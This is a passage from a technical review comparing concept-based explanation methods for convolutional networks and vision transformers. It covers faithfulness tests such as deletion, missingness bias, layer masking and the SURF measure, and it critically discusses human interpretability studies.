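| Photographs | Network | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE | Deletion score, CRAFT | Deletion score, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
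| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO | ResNet-34 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO | MobileNetV2 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| CelebA (faces) | ResNet-34 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| CelebA (faces) | MobileNetV2 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

FACE was better on both measures in every row, but a larger gain on one did not mean a larger gain on the other. For the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the divergence fell by only 8% while the deletion score rose a lot. On the faces, the divergence fell by more than 80% and the deletion score hardly moved. Bhusal and colleagues think the faces are a special case because that task has only four classes. Even so, closer agreement with the predictions is probably not the only reason the deletion scores improved. A small λ, the weight on the new term, helped everywhere, but values of 1,000 or more made the explanations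 of ImageNet and COCO worse.

They also offer a guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after reconstruction add up to at most √(2 · KL). For the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, this is √0.44, or about 0.66, so on average up to 33 percentage points of probability could move from some classes to others without violating the guarantee. For the faces, the figure is about 10 points, which is more useful.

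FACE and CRAFT sometimes highlight different concepts. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the body fur first. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted the face, and Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. That may be true, since faces show age. But FACE's agreement with the network's predictions is weak evidence for it, because a face concept and a hair concept could both preserve the label "grey hair". Covering the hair in some photographs and the face in others would be a better test.

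The FACE paper says that its method suits only convolutional networks and is not simple to extend to transformers. The obstacle is probably CRAFT's non-negative factorisation, which doesn't suit a transformer's signed activations. The term that FACE adds requires only running the rest of the network and computing gradients through it, so someone could attach it to an SAE instead and get the benefit on either architecture. This would combine a generic measure of agreement with an extractor that fits the layer.

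### A wrapper with causal losses

FACE compares predictions only when all the concepts are in place. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) also train on the effects of changing individual concepts. They freeze a trained network and replace its last stage with two new parts. An encoder turns the network's last features into one vector per concept, whose length shows whether the concept is present. An attention head then computes the output from these vectors alone. They call the result a causal concept wrapper.

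Besides the usual losses for the task and for the concept labels, the wrapper has four others:

- Necessity: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one that looks as if the concept were present should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: starting from a state with no concepts and adding the separate effects of those present should give the correct output.
- Independence: the separate effects of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.
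- Presence: each concept that is present should have at least an equal share of the total effect, so that one concept can't do all the work.

The necessity loss trains the head to ignore a concept that somebody inserts. This is an odd use of "necessity", because a concept is usually called necessary if the output would change without it. For example, an aircraft controller might have a "dive" concept that lowers the nose and a "climb" concept that raises it. If someone adds a "climb" vector during a dive, the loss trains the controller to keep diving exactly as before. This keeps stray concepts out of the explanation, but it may also make it harder to correct the wrapper by switching a concept on.

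The team evaluated the wrapper by measuring how much of the effect on the output passes through concepts that are present. For the two control tasks, they matched similar situations that differ in one concept, swapped the concept vectors between them one group at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the output. For the bird photographs, they set each concept to absent, one at a time. In the table, "Earlier model" means a previous wrapper for the control tasks and a concept bottleneck for the birds. The last column shows the share the present concepts would have if all concepts mattered equally.

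| Task | Wrapper with causal losses (%) | Wrapper without them (%) | Earlier model (%) | Equal effects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying behind another aircraft | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Driving round a track | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 | 33 |
| Classifying birds (CUB) | not tested | 91.3 | 41.6 | about 6 |

Most of the improvement over the earlier models appears even without the causal losses, so it comes from the wrapper's architecture. On the driving task, the losses made a difference well within the uncertainty. The wrapper used one number per concept on that task, and its error in reproducing the driver's actions was 28 times that of the earlier model. A version with 16 numbers per concept matched the network's outputs better, cutting the error from 0.042 to 0.0025, but its explanation was less tidy, with the share of the present concept falling to about 75%.

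The result for birds is less impressive than it looks. Each photograph has on average about 7 of the 112 concepts, so a present concept had roughly ten times the effect of an absent one in the concept bottleneck, although the absent concepts together accounted for more than half of the total effect. The wrapper predicted the concepts with 99.6% accuracy, but the frozen network had already trained on about 80% of the test images, and the species-level concept labels discussed earlier also make a high score easier to achieve.

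On the control tasks, the wrapper learns to copy the original network's actions. For the birds, it learns to predict the correct species and isn't trained to repeat the original network's mistakes. In both cases the last stage is new, and Rountree and colleagues specify that they measure effects within the wrapper. So although the method starts from an existing network, it explains a replacement, as with FaCT. The backbones tested included convolutional networks but no vision transformer, and the method uses only their final features, so the experiments can't show whether it would need to treat the two architectures differently.

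### What agreement in outputs can rule out

If an explainer's outputs differ from the network's, it has lost something the network uses. CRAFT's reconstructions of trains failed in this way, and plausible concepts could not make up for it. Agreement rules out this failure only for the images tested, and it does not show that the explanation is correct, even in simple cases. For example, FACE analyses one class at a time, and an explainer that did the same could replace the activations of every train photograph with the average for trains. The network would probably call nearly all of them trains, but this single "concept" would not show whether the network had recognised the wheels, the rails or the station.

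In the wrapper experiments, Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the four real ones in the flying task. The placebo carried 98.2% of the effect on the output without the causal losses and 28.2% with them. Yet the two versions flew about equally well (errors of 0.121 and 0.124) and predicted the real concepts equally accurately, so nothing in the outputs or concept labels showed that one explanation was almost entirely wrong. The causal losses helped a great deal here, but more than a quarter of the effect still passed through a concept that should have had none.

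Errors in the concept labels had a similar result. Making 10% of the labels wrong reduced the share of the effect due to the concepts that were present from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Changing concepts inside the explainer can expose such failures, but it can't show that the original network works the same way. Showing that requires making the same change in both. If removing "dive" from the wrapper makes the aircraft level off, removing the corresponding information from the original controller should do so too. This comparison requires access to the original's activations and a way to find "dive" in them. Finding it still requires a guess about how the network stores its concepts, although training for agreement makes a bad guess easier to detect.

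## Tests of faithfulness and what they assume about the network

To check an explainer against a network, researchers often remove a concept from the network's input or activations and see how the output changes. A concept can simply be deleted from the explanation's list, but the network still requires a number for every pixel and channel, so researchers have to choose numbers that represent the concept's absence. A choice that works for one architecture may fail for another.

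### Deletion tests

A deletion test starts from an explanation that ranks concepts by importance, such as "wheel", "window" and "road" for a photograph of a bus. The researcher removes "wheel", runs the network again and records its accuracy or its score for "bus". The researcher then removes "window" as well and continues down the list. If the score falls quickly, the explanation apparently ranks the right concepts first.

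*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) points out that most concept methods come with their own version of this test. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey. MCD, which represents a concept by a small subspace instead of a single direction, fills the gap by inpainting. CRAFT sets the concept's value to zero and rebuilds the activations from the remaining concepts. One version of CDISCO's test sets the network weights associated with the concept to zero. Steep falls can't be compared across these tests.

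Kumar and Ahuja see two problems with all of them. One is that no value reliably means "absent". Painting a red wing black removes "red wing" but adds "black wing". In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) blacked out the birds in photographs of prairie grouse, and the network often predicted "black grouse". Inpainting can fail in the opposite way, by drawing a dog's missing snout back in. Setting activations to zero is no safer. If the activation for "fur" lies between 2 and 6 in every photograph, the later layers have never received a zero there, and it need not mean "no fur".

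The other problem is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output for such inputs can be almost anything. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour only on unnatural inputs, which hid its reliance on an undesirable feature from explanation methods that use such inputs. Even without tampering, a score may fall because the input is broken rather than because the concept mattered. This may have happened in FaCT's early layers, where accuracy collapsed after deleting concepts that seemed only to store the average activation.

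### Holes in an image

How much a blacked-out region disturbs a network depends partly on the network's architecture. Suppose a convolutional filter computes the difference between neighbouring pixels. On a uniform row with the values 5, 5, 5, 5, it outputs 0, 0, 0. If someone blacks out the third pixel, the row becomes 5, 5, 0, 5 and the output is 0, −5, 5. The filter cannot skip the blacked-out pixel, so it responds to the two strong edges that pixel creates.

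A vision transformer can process an image with patches missing, so the researcher doesn't have to replace them with anything. After the network has cut the image into patches and added the position embeddings, the researcher deletes the tokens for the unwanted patches and passes on the rest. The deletion has to happen before the first attention layer mixes the tokens. If a token gives three patches attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, deleting the third changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

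Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, compared how a convolutional network and a transformer respond when parts of an image are removed. They trained a ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and a small vision transformer (22 million) on ImageNet, then removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 test images, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the tokens for the transformer. As more squares were removed, the ResNet increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. With a quarter of the image gone, its predictions were largely unrelated to the content. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. Even with half the image missing, the transformer's predictions were still spread roughly evenly over the classes, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old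 one.

The bias can make a deletion test useless. The experiments that showed this used LIME, which hides random regions of an image and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Repeating LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours produced explanations for the same image that agreed hardly more than random ones would. The deletion test then removed the regions ranked highest by the ResNet's own explanation, a second ResNet's, the transformer's, or a random ranking. All four made the ResNet change its answers at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the ResNet's own explanation from a random one. On the transformer, deletions based on its own explanation changed its answers most often, and random deletions had little effect.

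These explanations concern regions, but several concept methods also delete regions. The bias also appeared in InceptionV3, which Ghorbani and colleagues used to test ACE by removing concepts. The grey paint, rather than the loss of the concepts, may have caused some of the errors in that test.

The transformer was also much less disturbed than the ResNet when both received black squares, although dropping tokens worked better still. But architecture is only part of the cause. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half their patches blacked out, most of the bias went away and the deletion test again separated good explanations from random ones. Retraining hardly changed the transformer's behaviour. However, a test on the retrained ResNet doesn't directly check an explanation of the original.

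### How far dropping tokens helps

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) claims that a vision transformer can discard tokens without causing any missingness bias. This seems too strong, because the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, which could in principle reveal the outline of the removed region, at least to the nearest patch. If the discarded tokens covered a pair of sunglasses, that outline might still suggest sunglasses.

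The method also doesn't suit every transformer. In Swin, a missing patch would leave a gap when the network merges neighbouring patches. With a convolutional stem, a token may already contain information from a neighbouring patch. The choice of removal method therefore depends on where a network first combines information from different parts of the image, not only on whether it is a transformer.

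Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, examined the problem again, using a standard vision transformer on medical images. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer with and without parts of the image:

bias = KL(answers on damaged images ‖ answers on whole images)

If a network labels half of whole scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of damaged scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero if the proportions are the same for whole and damaged scans.

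On one set of images, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and still 0.150 when the transformer used attention masks to ignore the missing patches. A much simpler linear correction, which leaves the network unchanged and replaces its class scores z with Wz + b, reduced the bias to 0.009. The matrix W and the vector b are trained on pairs of whole and damaged images, so that the corrected answer for the damaged image matches the original answer for the whole one. Retraining the network worked better on brain scans, but the linear correction often matched or beat the more demanding remedies.

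These figures don't fit well with the earlier finding that transformers avoid the bias. One possible reason is that the measure counts some reasonable changes as bias, since a radiologist who saw only half of each scan would also find fewer tumours. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Sridhar and colleagues report that the skew towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely. They add that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on architecture and on the variety of the images.

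The correction might also cancel part of the effect that a deletion test is supposed to detect, because its training rewards keeping the original answer even when the evidence for it is gone.

### A mask that suits convolution

Balasubramanian and Feizi found a way to make a convolutional network work around a hole without retraining it. Their method, layer masking, sends a mask through the network along with the image and repeats these steps at every convolutional or pooling layer:

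1. Set everything inside the hole to zero.
2. Fill a border just inside the hole with averages of the visible neighbours, as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask, so that an output position counts as visible if its filter touched at least one visible position.

In the row 5, 5, 0, 5 from the earlier example, the filling step replaces the 0 with 5, which removes the false edges. The network's final average includes only the visible positions.

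The method relies on convolutional filters covering only a small neighbourhood, so most outputs depend either on the visible part alone or on the hole alone. It is architecture-aware in the strict sense, and it uses a property that holds however the network is trained. A global attention layer does not keep the two parts separate once the hidden patches have entered it.

Layer masking gave a large gain on a ResNet-50. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random squares and computed the area under the accuracy curve, which would be 1 if the network never made a mistake. The area was 0.181 with black squares, 0.240 with grey squares and 0.577 with layer masking. Layer masking also helped LIME find squares that mattered more to the network. Removing the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest left accuracy at 70% when LIME had used black squares, but at 33% when it had used layer masking.

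They also tested whether the network could use the outline of the masked region to identify the object. They cut each object-shaped mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which keeps the masked area the same but destroys the outline. The network relied less on the outline with layer masking than with black or grey paint. DeiT transformers were still more robust than the ResNet with layer masking. A ResNet-50 whose training images had included grey patches also performed well with missing regions, though it could still use the shape of the mask.

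### HU-MCD

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) builds layer masking into a concept explainer called HU-MCD. HU-MCD leaves each image segment at its original size and place and masks everything else, whereas ACE enlarges the segment and fills the rest with grey. HU-MCD takes the segments from the Segment Anything Model, groups those with similar activations, and represents each group by a subspace, as MCD does.

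The researchers had to change the masking for this purpose. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has filters 7 pixels wide, and filling a border of that width around a tightly cut tyre could erase its shape. They therefore run the first layer on the whole image and apply the mask afterwards, which gives the network a narrow band of context. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it so that a large piece of background doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it. They call this solution pragmatic but not flawless.

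In one study, 41 participants saw a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts it belonged to. They were right 70% of the time for HU-MCD, 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD. These results are evidence of plausibility. To test faithfulness, Grobrügge and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance from 500 images of ten ImageNet classes, and in a second test added them to an empty image. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in the deletion test. In the insertion test it clearly beat ACE, which was close to random, but its lead over MCD was smaller and sometimes vanished.

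HU-MCD differs from ACE and MCD in its segments as well as its masking, so this comparison doesn't prove that taking convolution into account makes an explainer more faithful. HU-MCD also uses masking both to find its concepts and to delete them, so it may do well partly because the test shares its assumptions. Running HU-MCD with grey paint and the same segments would show how much the masking contributes, and scoring both versions with a different removal method would guard against the shared assumption.

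### Surrogates instead of deletion

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use at all. They propose to leave the image alone and check whether the explanation is enough to compute the network's output. This requires a surrogate, a simple function s that takes the explanation E(x) of an image x and returns class scores. The error is the average distance between these scores and the network's own:

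error = average of d(φ(x), s(E(x)))

where φ is the network and d is some measure of distance. The result depends heavily on the choice of s. A complicated surrogate could do most of the work itself, and the user, who sees only the concepts and their importances, would be no wiser.

Their measure, SURF, uses the simplest option. The explanation gives each class i a list of concepts, where concept k has importance α(i, k) and is present in the image to the degree p(i, k). The surrogate multiplies and adds:

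ŷ(i) = Σ α(i, k) · p(i, k)

The last layer of a classifier has the same form. It computes the score of a class, apart from a constant, as the dot product of a weight vector w and the final activations h. Suppose w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1). The score is then 10. The vector w has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). A single concept with that direction and an importance of 5 is present to degree 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so importance times presence is 5 × 2 = 10, which is exactly the score.

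SURF uses two error measures because each has a weakness. The first is the average difference between class scores, which gives the highest-scoring class no more weight than any other. The second converts the scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, giving a number between 0 and 1. It mostly reflects the classes to which the network assigns high probability.

### The randomisation check

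Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they could already rank by faithfulness. They started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the last layer as in the example. They replaced its importances with random numbers, then did the same to its concept directions. A sensible measure should give a worse score at each step.

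They compared SURF with the measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. ICE's measure reconstructs the activations from the concepts and runs the network's own last layer on the result. ConceptSHAP's measure does the same, but reconstructs the activations with a small neural network of about a million parameters, trained for the purpose. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the object classes of the Caltech-101 dataset. "Agreement" is the share of images for which the surrogate and the network choose the same class, and "error" is the difference between their probabilities.

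| Explanation | ICE's measure: agreement (%) | ICE's measure: error | ConceptSHAP's measure: agreement (%) | ConceptSHAP's measure: error | SURF: agreement (%) | SURF: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.865 | 100 | 0 |
| Random importances | 100 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.865 | 97.5 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3 | 0.882 | 97.6 | 0.125 | 1.3 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure gives a perfect score even when the importances are random, because it never uses them. An explanation could call "sky" the most important feature of a bus and its score would not change. Under ConceptSHAP's measure, the fully random explanation scores far higher than the perfect one. The network trained for this measure probably decodes the activations from the random concepts, as the final classifier does in concept bottlenecks with random projections.

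Agreement on the top class is a poor measure of faithfulness, even with SURF's own surrogate. Agreement was still 97.5% with random importances, although the probabilities were badly wrong.

SURF could not fail the first row of this check, though, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate. That explanation also has only one concept for each class, which amounts to explaining "bus" by "resemblance to a bus". The user learns nothing from it, even though it is perfectly faithful to the last layer. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with a measure of how well people understand the concepts.

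### Seven methods on three architectures

The benchmark used five concepts per output for each method and covered three tasks: predicting objects with the ResNet-50, facial attributes with a MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network), and a person's age in years with a vision transformer. Lower errors are better, and a dash means the method could not run.

| Method | ResNet-50: error in probabilities | ResNet-50: agreement (%) | MobileNetV2: error in scores | Vision transformer: error in years |
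|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 | 6.77 | 32.6 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 | 7.75 | – |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 | 6.87 | – |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 | 5.55 | – |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 | 2.83 | – |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 | – | – |
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2 | 3.16 | 3.67 |

Even in the best result on the ResNet-50, almost a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes, on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. That is a little harsh on methods that find concepts separately for each class. CRAFT, for instance, learns its train concepts from pictures of trains, but SURF also uses them to compute a train score for pictures of pianos. Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the large errors. CRAFT also takes its importances from Sobol indices, which can rank concepts correctly without being the right weights for a sum. A poor SURF score may therefore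 mean that a method was designed for a narrower task than the one SURF tests.

HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD on the ResNet-50 when both have few concepts, but MCD overtakes it as the number grows. The SAE has about half of HU-MCD's error, even though it makes no special provision for convolution. However, it also learns one dictionary for all classes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of architecture-awareness itself.

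The last column is mostly empty. ICE (in the non-negative version tested) and CRAFT can't handle the transformer's negative activations, Kumar and Ahuja found MCD incompatible with it, and ConceptSHAP works only for classification. HU-MCD needs changes to the network, and only the ResNet-50 was compatible with them. So several supposedly generic methods need a particular kind of architecture to run at all. The table doesn't show whether the SAE is more faithful on one architecture than on another, because the task changes along with the network.

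### What the last layer leaves out

SURF has a more serious limitation for comparing architectures. It examines only the final linear layer, but the differences between architectures all come before that layer. A ResNet-50 averages its last feature map into one vector, while a vision transformer usually takes the vector of its class token. Both then multiply that vector by a matrix of weights.

Suppose a concept called "wheel" contributes 4 to the score for "bus" in both networks. SURF can confirm that contribution, but it can't show whether the network detected wheels, road surface or the outline of the whole vehicle, or whether it would have found the same wheels at half the size. An architecture-aware explainer is meant to describe these steps better than a generic one. It could do so and still get the same SURF score, even if its description were much better, or it could describe them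 worse and get a higher score.

Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF doesn't apply to intermediate layers, since the path from there to the output isn't linear. One can instead reconstruct an intermediate layer's activations from the concepts and run the rest of the real network on them, as FACE does. This works at any depth and on any architecture. But like ICE's measure, this method doesn't test the importance assigned to each concept, so it needs a second test that changes one or more concepts at a time.

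### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make such changes systematically in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, looking for two kinds of minimal set. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when all other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction. A set is minimal if every concept in it is needed, so one image can have many such sets of different sizes.

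Suppose a network answers "ship" whenever the contributions of the concepts present add up to more than 2.5, and an image contains "harbour" (contributing 3), "water" (2) and "mast" (2). The abductive explanations are "harbour" alone and "water" with "mast", since either is enough for the answer. Removing any single concept leaves at least 4, so the answer stays the same. The contrastive explanations are therefore pairs, "harbour" with "water" and "harbour" with "mast", because removing either pair leaves only 2 and changes the answer.

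Someone who tested the concepts one at a time would find none of them necessary and might conclude that the network used something else. Deleting harbour, water and mast in that order would show the change after two steps, but not that water and mast are enough without the harbour.

The researchers applied this to CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19 (an older convolutional network), using photographs of animals and vehicles and satellite images of land. They took the concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder and learned linear maps between CLIP's activation space and that of each network. To test a set, they erased concepts from the image's vector in CLIP's space, mapped the result back to the network's space, and ran the network's last stage on it. For each of the four behaviours they report in detail, such as recognising cars or mistaking lakes for pasture, five or fewer explanations covered every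 image under at least one erasure method.

### Erasing a concept from activations

The erasure step brings back both problems of the deletion test. Concept vectors usually overlap, so erasing one also weakens others. Suppose "sea" has the vector (1, 0), "harbour" has (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the activations (2, 1). Its harbour score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing the sea component gives (0, 1), and the harbour score drops by 60%, to 0.8, although it should not have changed.

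One of the three erasure methods, which Canizales and colleagues introduce, prevents this. It finds the nearest vector that scores zero for every erased concept and keeps every other concept's score unchanged. In the example this is (0, 2.5), with a sea score of 0 and a harbour score of 2. But the second activation has risen from 1 to 2.5, a value that perhaps no real image produces. Protecting the other concepts can therefore push the activations further from anything the network has learned to process.

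No method was best throughout, and the other two have different weaknesses. SpLiCE first rewrites the image's vector as a sum of a few concepts. On VGG19, this step often changed the prediction before any concept was erased, so the researchers left it out for that network. LEACE makes a concept undetectable to any linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible, but it was so slow that the search for abductive explanations often failed.

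The search also relies on an assumption, because 300 concepts have too many combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues assume that if a set of concepts reproduces the network's original answer, restoring another erased concept won't change that answer. This can fail, for instance if restoring "road" changes the answer from "ship" to "lorry". They checked the assumption by adding up to ten random concepts to sets that seemed sufficient. The prediction stayed the same in between 52.5% and 99.1% of the checks, depending on the behaviour, so a claim that some concepts suffice is sometimes unreliable. They prove that contrastive explanations don't need the assumption, which makes a claim that removing certain concepts changes the answer more reliable, provided that the erasure itself works.

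Some of the sets are odd. One common explanation for CLIP's correctly recognised ships was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". CLIP may use some feature that ships share with sausages, or the sausage vector may happen to point in a useful direction. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, but Canizales and colleagues suspect that the translation into CLIP's space may be the cause. A difference between two networks' explanations could therefore come from the translation rather than from their architectures.

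These experiments, like SURF, act on the vector just before the network's last stage. Erasing a concept in an earlier layer would be more informative, but what has to be erased depends on the network. In DINOv2, erasing "rabbit" from the patch tokens on the animal would leave the "rabbit, but not here" concept in the tokens on the grass. In an early convolutional layer, only positions whose receptive fields include part of the rabbit can contain information about it.

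### A protocol for testing architecture-awareness

None of these tests alone can show that an explainer is more faithful because it takes the architecture into account, but a combination could. Take an explainer with a convolution-like assumption, such as one that applies the same concept detector at every position and combines neighbouring positions, and a generic explainer without it. The experiment could then run as follows:

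1. Train a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the same images and freeze both. Fit both explainers to each network, so that neither explainer can change what it is supposed to explain.
2. Give the explainers the same number of concepts, the same number of parameters and the same training images. Otherwise the larger one may win simply because it can store more.
3. Repeat everything with random concept directions, and retrain any part of the explainer or surrogate that learns. Count only the improvement over this control. ConceptSHAP's measure would have failed at this step.
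4. Remove image regions in a way that suits each network, by dropping tokens before the first attention layer of the transformer and by layer masking in the convolutional network. First remove random regions and check that the answers don't drift towards a few unrelated classes. Then repeat the test with a removal method that neither explainer uses internally.
5. Test an intermediate layer as well as the last one. Reconstruct its activations from the concepts, run the rest of the network, and then erase single concepts and small sets to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

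Because the removal methods differ, the raw scores of the two networks aren't comparable, but the gap between the two explainers on each network is useful. Suppose the generic explainer has an error of 0.30 on the convolutional network and the convolution-like one has 0.20. If their errors on the transformer are 0.35 and 0.25, the gain is 0.10 on both networks, and the convolution-like explainer is probably better in general. If the transformer errors are instead 0.35 and 0.36, the convolution-like explainer helps only where its assumption matches the network, as one would expect if architecture-awareness were the reason for the gain. Sinha and colleagues looked for the opposite pattern in accuracy.

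The experiment needs several training runs of each network and explainer, because a gap of 0.10 means little if repeated runs differ by as much. It should also include a transformer that has become nearly shift-equivariant through training. If the convolution-like explainer also does well on that transformer, its success depends on the regularity the network has learned, whether or not the architecture guarantees it.

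## Comparing the concepts of different architectures

The proposed experiment never compares the two networks' scores with each other. Many people want that comparison, for instance to learn whether a transformer and a convolutional network recognise a bus by the same concepts. They need to use one explanation method for both networks, and its assumptions may suit one of them better. If they suit the convolutional network better, the method might split "wheel" into three vague pieces in the transformer, even if both networks represent wheels equally clearly.

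According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), Network Dissection, from 2017, was probably the first method for comparing the concepts of different architectures. It checked every unit of four convolutional networks against photographs in which people had outlined concepts from a list, and ranked the networks by how many units matched a concept closely enough. A unit that detected something missing from the list did not count. The method also looked for concepts only in single units, so a network that stored them as directions across many units would have scored badly, even if its concepts were clear.

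### Correcting for guesswork

In a later study by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They were right 83% of the time for a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and 80% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, so the ResNet seemed slightly easier to interpret.

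Colin and colleagues noticed that people can pass this test without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the new images, the other new image is probably the right answer. To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials, and for the transformer, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials.

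| Network | Original score (%) | Score with uninformative images (%) | Difference (points) | Difference as a share of the possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 60.0 | 23.0 | 57.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80 | 53.6 | 26.4 | 56.9 |

When each network is measured from its own baseline, the transformer does better, and Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But that conclusion depends on how one corrects for the baseline. The last column divides each difference by 100% minus the baseline. This is the right calculation if participants either understand a unit or fall back on elimination, and it puts the two networks almost level. So the control shows that the original three-point lead means little, but it is weaker evidence that the transformer is easier to interpret.

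### Six transformers and one recipe

Colin and colleagues then designed two tests that offered no wrong answers to eliminate, and applied them to six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that other systems build on. Of these four, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text.

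For each network, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on its patch tokens. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they picked the three SAE features that mattered most to a classifier trained on top of the network. Participants saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active. In one task they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and in the other they described the feature in their own words. After quality checks, the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

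The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a value below the heatmap's mean. Then

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If a feature is active in a small area, perhaps 80% of pixels lie below the mean, so m = 0.8. A click with p = 0.9 then scores 0.75, and a click with p = 0.4 scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for every feature, but a click at a random position scores 0.75 − 0.5m on average, which is 0.35 in this example and 0.5 only when m is 0.5. The chance level therefore still varies between features, and this puts concentrated features at a disadvantage. People may also click on the main object out of habit, so repeating the control with uninformative images would be worthwhile here.

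"Fit" measures how well a written description matches the feature's images according to CLIP, with a chance level of 0.19. "Agreement" measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The table gives each network's median scores, except for confidence, which is an average.

| Network | Trained on | Clicks (%) | Fit | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
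| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The label-trained ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are the same size, on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2's features and worst at locating them, so a researcher's impression that a concept is clear is weak evidence that it is.

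All six networks are vision transformers, and the five larger ones have nearly the same architecture, yet their click scores span 15 points. These differences show the effect of training but not how a convolutional network would compare.

Two properties of a network correlated with higher scores. The first was how concentrated its features are within the image, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with clicks, 0.99 with fit and 0.82 with agreement. The second was how well similarity in the network's representations matches human similarity judgments at a coarse level, for instance whether a buffalo is closer to a spider than to grass. These correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset and 0.6 to 0.71 on another, where they were not significant. Matching human judgments of fine differences, such as those between butterfly species, did not predict higher scores.

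The researchers computed concentration from the same kind of heatmap they used to score the clicks, so part of the 0.91 may come from the method. The correlation with agreement is better evidence because the agreement score doesn't use heatmaps.

Accuracy on ImageNet and two other benchmarks did not correlate significantly with any of the three measures, and Colin and colleagues call interpretability and performance orthogonal. But with six networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between fit and performance at labelling every pixel was −0.77, which could easily be chance but could also be a real trade-off that six networks are too few to confirm.

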